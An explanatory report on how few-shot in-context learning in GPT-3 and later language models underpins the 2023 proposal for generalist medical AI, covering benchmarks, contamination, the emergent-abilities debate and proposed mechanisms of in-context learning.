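# Few-shot learning in large language models as a precedent for general clinical models

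## Language models, prompts and the proposal for a general clinical model

Few-shot learning is the ability of a large language model to take on a task from a few worked examples in its input, without retraining. It became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI described its GPT-3 model. In 2023 a group of medical AI researchers cited GPT-3 as a reason to expect general clinical models, systems that would each do many medical tasks on request and largely replace the single-purpose tools now in use. Their forecast rests partly on an analogy between text and medicine, and judging that analogy requires some knowledge of how language models work.

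### From pre-training to prompting

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token comes next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. To produce text, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers used in a long series of arithmetic operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

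Pre-training sets the model's parameters. A training program runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

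Until then, the usual next step was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on labelled examples of one task and changes its parameters again. Brown and colleagues said this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, and they wanted to avoid it for several reasons. A new dataset has to be collected for every new task. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can come to rely on accidental regularities in the data, so a good benchmark score can overstate how well it does the underlying task. Finally, people can do most language tasks after a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

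The alternative, called in-context learning, is to leave the parameters unchanged and specify the task in the prompt, the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. Each worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several. The GPT-3 experiments typically used 10 to 100 in few-shot prompts, because that was how many fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once.

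Here is an invented clinical prompt with two demonstrations:

```
Does the patient have a fever now? Answer yes or no.

Temperature 38.9 on arrival, shivering overnight -> yes
No fever since Tuesday, cough improving -> no
Feverish at home last week, 36.8 this morning, eating well ->
```

The model only has to continue the last line. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Brown and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the permitted continuations (here "yes" and "no") and took the more probable one. The demonstrations show the form of the answer, and the second also suggests that a past fever does not count, which matters for the third patient. Without the demonstrations, the prompt would be zero-shot. The model's parameters do not change in either case, so the demonstrations do not improve its answers to a later prompt that omits them.

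Brown and colleagues meant terms such as "few-shot learning" to be neutral on whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in pre-training. Medical writers have sometimes used these terms more loosely. *Operationalizing and Implementing Pretrained, Large Artificial Intelligence Linguistic Models* (Sezgin, Sirrianni and Linwood, 2022), an early proposal to use GPT-3 for hospital triage chats and summaries, describes few-shot learning as training on hundreds to thousands of instances. The GPT-3 experiments used far fewer examples and did not train the model on them.

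### Medical AI built one task at a time

Most medical AI models have been trained for a single task on labeled data. *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), the proposal that cited GPT-3, gives the example of a chest X-ray model. Its developers train it on a dataset in which every image is labeled positive or negative for pneumonia. The resulting model can only detect pneumonia, so it cannot write the report that a radiologist would write about the same image.

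CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a model of this kind, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. It takes an image and returns a probability of pneumonia, along with a heat map of the areas that contributed most. On 420 test images it scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. Four radiologists averaged 0.387. The narrow approach could therefore work very well at its own task, but that task was built into the network. To cover 14 conditions instead of one, the team had to replace the last layer with one that had 14 outputs and change the formula that guided training. Such a system cannot answer a question that has no output of its own, such as whether a patch of fluid has grown since last week.

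(Pranav Rajpurkar, the first author of *CheXNet*, went on to conceive the 2023 proposal. The case against single-task models came partly from people who had built good ones.)

A second weakness appears even when the task stays the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health scored 0.750 on new images from the same source and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A model trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from that hospital and 0.717 on those from the National Institutes of Health.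 Performance was significantly worse on images from outside hospital systems in three of five comparisons.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on pooled data from both hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Part of the explanation is that the hospital helped predict pneumonia. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a network identified the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on.

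The standard remedy is to label more data and retrain the model, which is very expensive for some tasks. *Super-Generalist* (2026) gives the example of models that outline organs or lesions, which need labels for every small volume element of a scan. It adds that a new task often means new annotation and retraining from scratch. When Moor and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks.

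### The 2023 proposal

The paper by Moor and colleagues is a Perspective in *Nature* that argues for a forecast and presents no new model or experiment. Its authors came from Stanford, Harvard, Yale, Toronto and the Scripps Research Translational Institute. The journal received the manuscript on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Moor and colleagues called their proposed systems generalist medical AI, or GMAI. By "generalist" they meant models that would be widely used across medicine, "largely replacing task-specific models".

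The first page of the proposal for a general clinical model describes GPT-3 as having carried out "entirely new tasks that it had never explicitly been trained for", simply from text prompts containing a few examples. This is a stronger reading than OpenAI's own. A task can be new because nobody fine-tuned the model for it, or because nothing like it occurred in the training text. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI repeatedly showed that GPT-3 could do tasks that were new in the first sense, but they were openly unsure about the second. They thought that GPT-3 might learn some artificial word puzzles from scratch, and that it must have learned translation in pre-training. Much of ordinary clinical work is new only in the first, weaker sense, since textbooks and journals describe it at length, whereas an emerging disease is new in both.

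Three capabilities would distinguish a GMAI model. First, a user could give it a task by describing the task in plain language ("dynamic task specification"), for instance by asking how many millimetres thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound image. Second, it could freely combine different types of data. It would convert images, notes, laboratory results and genomic profiles into tokens, process them all in one network, and could answer with text, speech or a marked-up image. Third, it would represent medical knowledge formally, for example through knowledge graphs (databases of concepts and the relations between them), and use it to reason about unfamiliar cases and explain the result.

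GPT-3 is a precedent only for the ability to take on a task from a description or examples. Moor and colleagues pointed to Gato as a precedent for handling mixed data, since it could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. They conceded, in discussing medical reasoning, that existing models such as GPT-3 handled only text and did not yet reliably produce factual statements. They had some medical evidence, however. CheXzero could detect dozens of diseases on chest X-rays after learning from the reports that accompanied the images, without explicit disease labels, and general language models had reached passing scores on questions from the US medical licensing examination.

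On this basis, the paper outlines six applications, from drafting radiology reports to designing proteins. Its two most ambitious claims are specific enough to test.

In the first prompt, a clinician gives the model the medical histories of ten earlier patients with Langya henipavirus, a new virus of animal origin that researchers reported in feverish patients in China in 2022, and asks how likely it is that the current patient has it too. This is much harder than finding a mention of fever in a note. All ten patients have the disease, so the model must rely on its pre-training to know how similar patients with other illnesses differ. An accurate estimate of the probability also depends on how common the infection is among the patients the clinician sees, and the ten case histories don't include that information.

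Moor and colleagues also proposed in-context learning as an answer to distribution shift. If a hospital bought a new X-ray scanner, its staff could adapt the model by putting a small set of example images in the prompt, whereas a conventional model would need retraining on an entirely new dataset. If it worked, this would remove much of the trouble that Zech and colleagues had documented. But Moor and colleagues cautioned that researchers had so far observed in-context learning predominantly in large language models, and that a GMAI model would need training on extremely diverse data from many sources and of many types to adapt in this way. The scanner example therefore extended a finding about text to images, for which they thought the evidence was thinner.

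The paper leaves some room for specialist models despite the phrase "largely replacing", since it expects developers to build small, cheap ones on top of a general model's internal representations. In *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist-Specialist Collaboration*, He, Nie and colleagues (2026), again including Rajpurkar, describe a system in which specialist models pass their predictions and similar past cases to a general model as context, and the general model makes the final diagnosis. They report that the combination did better at diagnosis from medical images than general or specialist models alone. In-context learning plays a supporting role here, with single-task models supplying part of the prompt. Replacement had also not begun among FDA-approved devices by September 2026, when The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*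 counted 1,614 devices, none of them running on a large language model.

### The inference from GPT-3

Moor and colleagues do not set their reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, but the part that depends on GPT-3 comes to this:

1. Scale produced few-shot generality in text. A large enough model, trained only to predict the next token, can do many language tasks from an instruction or a few demonstrations.
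2. Medical tasks are similar in kind to those language tasks.
3. Therefore scaled-up models with suitable medical data will do new medical tasks with few or no labels.

Premise 1 is an experimental result, though GPT-3 matched fine-tuned systems on some benchmarks and did little better than chance on others. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which is much more plausible for some tasks than for others. Summarising a discharge letter is already a language task, but reading a scan becomes one only if turning images into tokens preserves what the radiologist needs to see and the training data are varied enough for a few examples to steer the model.

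In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) share the ambition of a model that adapts to new settings without retraining, but they argue that prompting alone cannot reliably cope when the set of possible diagnoses changes, as it does with newly recognised syndromes or revised diagnostic criteria. That objection applies to the Langya case. The adaptation they propose has a limit there too, because it applies knowledge the model already has, which would not include a virus unknown at the time of training. They also worry more broadly about what they call contextual errors, answers that look reasonable on the record but miss something particular to the patient or the place. Their paper is also a Perspective, so both sides rest on argument. The *Nature Medicine* version, *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026), repeats the warning that prompting, like fine-tuning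 and retrieval from outside databases, can scale poorly and risks contextual errors.

In early 2023, a month before the proposal appeared, *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 80 models trained on clinical text or structured health records. Most had learned from small, narrow clinical datasets or from public biomedical literature, and their developers had tested them on tasks that gave little insight into their usefulness to a health system. These findings do not count against the conclusion in step 3, but they mean that it was then mostly an extrapolation from outside medicine.

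Even if the conclusion is true, safe use on patients requires a further step for which GPT-3 offers no precedent. The model has to be reliable, giving correct answers consistently across patients and across different wordings of the same request. It has to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. And someone has to validate it by testing it under conditions close enough to real use for the results to hold there. A model that can do a task from three examples may still meet none of these requirements. Brown and colleagues warned that GPT-3 was not necessarily well calibrated on novel inputs, which are where few-shot prompting has most to offer.

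Moor and colleagues listed the main parts of this gap among the challenges still to overcome. They noted that developers need to validate a single-purpose tool only for its purpose, but users can give general models tasks that nobody has tested, which makes it "categorically more challenging to anticipate all of their failure modes". They suggested that the software warn users who go beyond its approved uses. Individual answers are also harder to check. One radiologist can verify a classification made from one scan, but a treatment recommendation that draws on scans, tissue slides and the literature might need a panel of specialists. They called it vitally important that the models express uncertainty accurately, and pointed out that any fault in a general model would spread to every application built on it.

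Eric Topol, who supervised the 2023 paper jointly with Rajpurkar, returned to the subject in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026). He remains optimistic about systems that combine all of a patient's data, but judges that large language models for now "lack readiness for broad medical use". He ranks the reading of medical images highest among AI's achievements so far. The leading evidence for it is a randomised trial in more than 100,000 women of AI support for a single task, finding breast cancer on mammograms.

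## What GPT-3 showed and what it claimed about scale

The 2023 argument for general clinical models starts from the premise that scale enabled language models to perform many tasks from only a few examples of each. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments in which OpenAI trained eight language models of different sizes and gave them all the same tests.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, could already do some tasks without labelled examples. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from the text of about 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), its developers described existing AI systems as "narrow experts" and said they wanted more general ones. They suspected that a model could learn the necessary skills from ordinary web pages. For example, someone writing in English may quote a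 French sentence and add a translation, so a model that predicts such pages well has to learn some French.

GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight tests of text prediction without any training on those datasets. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 on F1, which here measures the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. But Brown and colleagues noted a year later that the best CoQA systems were by then more than 35 points ahead, and that GPT-2 scored only 4% on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions.

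The GPT-3 team thought a much larger model might close the gap. To find out, they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-3. All eight had the same amount of training text and the same limit on prompt length. The team tested each model with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts on more than two dozen published datasets and several tasks of its own.

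GPT-3's published few-shot scores drew on many more labelled examples than the hundred or so, at most, that each prompt held. For most tests, the team drew a new random set of demonstrations for each question from the task's training data, so the scores averaged over better and worse sets. Where it could, the team also tried several numbers of demonstrations on separate labelled questions and kept the number that worked best. This matters to anyone with little data, such as a hospital with 32 labelled notes, which has only one set to choose from.

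### Strong and weak results

The table compares GPT-3's scores on six tests with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues listed. Scores are F1 for CoQA and DROP, and the percentage of correct answers for the others.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
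| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The TriviaQA result was the most impressive of these because GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone, whereas the earlier system that scored 68.0 had been fine-tuned for the task and could retrieve text from 21 million documents. On RACE-h, demonstrations added about one point, and GPT-3 remained about 43 points behind the best earlier result.

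In the LAMBADA task, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model gives some of its probability to longer continuations. A few fill-in-the-blank demonstrations make the format clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. A single demonstration was worse than none, perhaps because the models needed several to recognise the pattern.

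GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two pieces of text. The WiC test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 got 49.4% right with demonstrations, where guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt did not help. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3 did somewhat better in the last of the test's three rounds, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best earlier result. Brown and colleagues still listed ANLI with WiC among the tasks where it did little better than chance. Clinical work includes many such comparisons, such as checking whether a discharge letter contradicts the medication list.

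On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests that includes WiC, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. Few-shot prompting could therefore replace much of the labelling needed to match an ordinary fine-tuned model, but it fell well short of the best one.

The team also invented tasks that were unlikely to appear in GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80.2% of three-digit sums and about a quarter of four-digit sums right. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of two-digit sums right and less than 10% of anything harder. Memorization doesn't seem to explain these results, because only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data in the forms the team searched for,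 and GPT-3's errors included failing to carry a one.

Brown and colleagues summarised the effect of size by plotting average accuracy over 42 benchmarks against the number of parameters. The zero-shot average rises steadily and the few-shot average rises faster, so the gap between them widens. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warned that the graph was not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". It combines tests with different chance levels, and the average can rise even if the largest model still scores at chance on some tasks. The graph also doesn't show why the gap widens. Larger models may learn more from demonstrations, or they may only be better at recognising which familiar task the demonstrations belong to.

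### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test question during training may answer it from memory. This problem, called contamination, was a serious concern for GPT-3 because most of its training text and many of the tests came from the web.

Before training, the OpenAI team searched for runs of 13 words that occurred in both the training text and a test. It removed each match, along with 200 characters on either side, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered the bug after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much.

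"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tried to measure how overlap between the benchmarks and the training text affected GPT-3's scores. For each benchmark, it removed every question that shared a run of words with the training text (usually 8 to 13 words, depending on question length) and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining questions. The search flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed on the remaining questions, and many of the matches were harmless. For three reading tests, the search flagged over 90% of questions, but in every case the team inspected, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions and answers.

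Two results looked more doubtful:

- **PIQA**, a test of everyday physical common sense. The search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 did 3 percentage points worse on the rest. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so the flagged questions may just have been easier. The team could not prove this.
- **Winograd**, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The search flagged 45% of the questions, and the score fell by 2.6% without them. The training data did contain 132 of the 273 questions, in a different format.

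Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk. They dropped five other datasets because the training data contained nearly all of their text.

This was an unusually open account of a mistake, and it makes it unlikely that memorisation greatly inflated scores on most of the tests, though it does not rule out smaller effects. The clean questions might be easier than the flagged ones, which would hide a benefit from memorisation, but the team thought this unlikely because so many of the score changes were close to zero. A search for identical runs of words will also miss paraphrased questions.

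### Limits that the GPT-3 team acknowledged

Brown and colleagues described a range of possibilities, from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one from the prompt. In between, a model might recognise a task that appeared in its training data in another format, or adapt a general skill such as question answering to a particular style.

The best evidence in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" that GPT-3 could learn a new task from demonstrations came from a puzzle in which it had to recover a word with random punctuation marks or spaces inserted between the letters. Such strings are rare in ordinary text. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Translation is closer to recognizing a task from training, since about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. A good few-shot score on a clinical task could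 come from either learning the task or recognizing it.

The team warned about calibration because GPT-3's performance varied much more than people's across standard benchmarks. Uneven accuracy is a reason to worry about calibration but doesn't measure it. A model could do badly on WiC and still be well calibrated there if it gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

GPT-3's writing could be fluent without being reliable. In one experiment, about 80 people tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by human journalists. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, although they spotted 86% of the articles from a deliberately bad model. GPT-3 was given only a headline and subtitle, not the facts of the story. Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could help readers identify such articles.

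"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that scaling up next-token prediction alone will probably reach its limits eventually. Pre-training weights every token equally, so an error in a drug dose counts for no more than an error in an adjective, and a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. The paper suggests learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding other kinds of data such as images.

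### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

The case for scale begins with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. As models grow, each tenfold increase in training compute reduces the average loss by roughly the same percentage. The GPT-3 models continued this trend through another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

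Users care about performance on tasks rather than loss, and task performance improves less regularly with scale. GPT-3's TriviaQA score grew smoothly with size, but its arithmetic improved abruptly between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the larger models in three families, including GPT-3, did much better.

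The GPT-3 team suspected that its model failed on WiC because it read text only from left to right, and suggested training a large model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance on WiC. Wei and colleagues concluded that more scale had been enough. They cautioned that some abilities might never appear, and that others might appear but stop improving before they were good enough to use.

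If abilities do emerge in this way, a clinical task that today's model can't do might be easy for the next one, but a developer couldn't know this in advance.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability *p*⁵. Here is how five imaginary models of increasing size would do:

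| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount each time, while the share of fully correct answers stays low at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With only 30 questions, the weakest model would score zero more than a third of the time and might appear to have no ability.

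Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text. The other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first, so a rise in that option's probability doesn't change the score until it exceeds the others.

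Wei and colleagues had considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought strict scoring of long answers didn't fully explain the jumps, since jumps also occurred in classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of multiple-choice scoring partly answers that objection. They claimed to have shown that some reported examples of emergence were probably artefacts, but not to have ruled emergence out.

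Their argument is strongest as advice that developers should use finer measures to forecast progress. It matters less for deciding whether a model is useful. A prescription with four of its five tokens right is still wrong, so exact match may be the appropriate score. The number of usable answers can then rise suddenly even if the model has been improving gradually.

### The dispute after 2023

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that survived a change of scoring. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test sets, however large they were. On eight of these sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems,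 it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. (A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 11%. The figure would differ for another body of text or another way of dividing it into tokens.)

For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This probability can rise gradually, but it showed the same threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, and it improved even before the threshold. Du and colleagues argued that a model can improve its Brier score without performing better on the task, merely by spreading its probability more evenly over the options when it doesn't know the answer. On balance, this is good evidence that some thresholds are real, at least for a particular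 set of models and training data.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the other 28, performance jumped, got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved predictably in one research group's set-up but erratically in another's, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues had data from only two projects, and they thought better methods might make prediction more reliable. Still, their results are a strong reason not to assume that an untested clinical task will follow the average trend.

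Researchers also disagree about what tests of emergence measure. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues pointed out that few-shot prompts mix the ability under study with the ability to learn from examples. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. This would undermine the idea that scale brings many separate new skills, but in-context learning would still be an important product of pre-training.

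The dispute remained unsettled in 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of task performance as a remaining challenge and tries to replace simple formulas with a trained forecasting model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but grows steadily on a finer one.

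### What later training added

Performance did not depend on size alone. Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. Du and colleagues note that it also used less computing. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter Google model did not.

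A larger change came from instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction, so that it learns to follow instructions for tasks outside the training set. The GPT-3 experiment ruled out fine-tuning, whereas this method uses it once for all tasks instead of once for each. Wei and colleagues report that in an early experiment with FLAN, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at 68 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so the apparent size threshold depended partly on model design.

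OpenAI's InstructGPT added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model's parameters to make the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of much larger models on a broad range of requests. Although the small model didn't necessarily know more, the raters' preference shows that pre-training had left the larger models poor at giving people what they asked for, and that further training could correct this in a much smaller model.

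These methods make it harder to attribute later models' abilities to scale alone. When an instruction-tuned model handles a new clinical request without demonstrations, it draws on both its pre-training and its training on thousands of other requests. The training of reasoning models differs even more from GPT-3's, because developers use more reinforcement learning to teach them to work through problems in steps.

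## How examples in a prompt change a model's answer

The GPT-3 team left open whether a model learns a task from a few-shot prompt or only recognises one from pre-training. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of in-context learning and tested them by putting wrong labels in prompts and by disabling parts of the network. The explanations differ most over tasks that pre-training did not cover, such as diagnosing a new disease.

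### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the structure of ordinary documents. A biographical web page, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such pages well, a model has to infer what kind of page it is processing, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call the document's concept. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the model can use the same skill to infer that each line pairs a name with a nationality, and answer "Polish".

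For a limited set of concepts, the formula is:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum over concepts averages the probability each one implies for the answer, giving more weight to concepts that fit the prompt better. Demonstrations work by changing these weights. By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its probability before the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

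Take the fever prompt from the start of this report, and suppose that the model has two candidate tasks. Under the first, the answer is "yes" if the note mentions a fever at any time. Under the second, it is "yes" only if the patient has a fever now. Before any demonstrations, the first task is nine times as probable as the second. Each demonstration is a note about a past fever with the answer "no", and that answer has a probability of 18% under the first task and 90% under the second. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second task by five:

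| Demonstrations | Odds, second task to first | Probability of the second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | 93% |

For a new patient whose fever ended last week, the probability of "no" rises from 25% without demonstrations to 85% with three. A demonstration that pairs a note about a current fever with the answer "yes" would fit both tasks equally well, so it would not change the odds. On this account, the most useful demonstrations are cases that the candidate tasks would label differently.

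Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept becomes the most probable as demonstrations accumulate, even though a list of unrelated examples looks unlike a normal document. The main condition is that each demonstration carries enough information about the concept to outweigh this mismatch. They also found in-context learning in small models trained on artificial text generated from hidden concepts. But the proof assumes that the task in the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the training text. Under Bayes' rule, no number of demonstrations can raise the probability of a concept that starts at zero.

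### Copying a pattern

The Bayesian account describes what a model might compute, but not which parts of the network compute it. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and two more lists, a key and a value, for each available position. It then adds up the values, giving the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query.

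Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. This takes two heads, the first of which, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, attends to positions whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A looser version that matched similar rather than identical text could label a new case by copying the label of a similar example in the prompt.

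The Anthropic team followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models suddenly became much better at using context, and changes to the architecture that shifted the heads' formation also shifted this improvement. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the benefit of context. For large models, the team had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and it called the hypothesis preliminary. The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as few-shot accuracy.

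That choice of measure affects how important induction heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The outputs of function-vector heads form a compact representation of the task, which researchers can add to a model's computation to make it do the task without demonstrations. Disabling these heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided that the top function-vector heads stayed intact. Induction heads mattered more on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used.

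Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that simple copying helps a model acquire the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

### Attention that imitates gradient descent

Developers normally train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can reproduce one such step on the examples in its prompt.

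Their basic task is linear regression, in which a model predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by a weight *W*. For *N* examples and a step size *η*, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weight by:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If *W* starts at zero, the new prediction for a query *x* is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. An attention layer can compute that sum with the inputs as keys and the answers as values.

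Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. The match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With a step size of 0.4 and two examples, the layer multiplies this sum by 0.2 and predicts 6, which is correct. Gradient descent would give the same answer by changing *W* from 0 to 2 and then multiplying it by 3, whereas the attention layer does so without changing any of its parameters.

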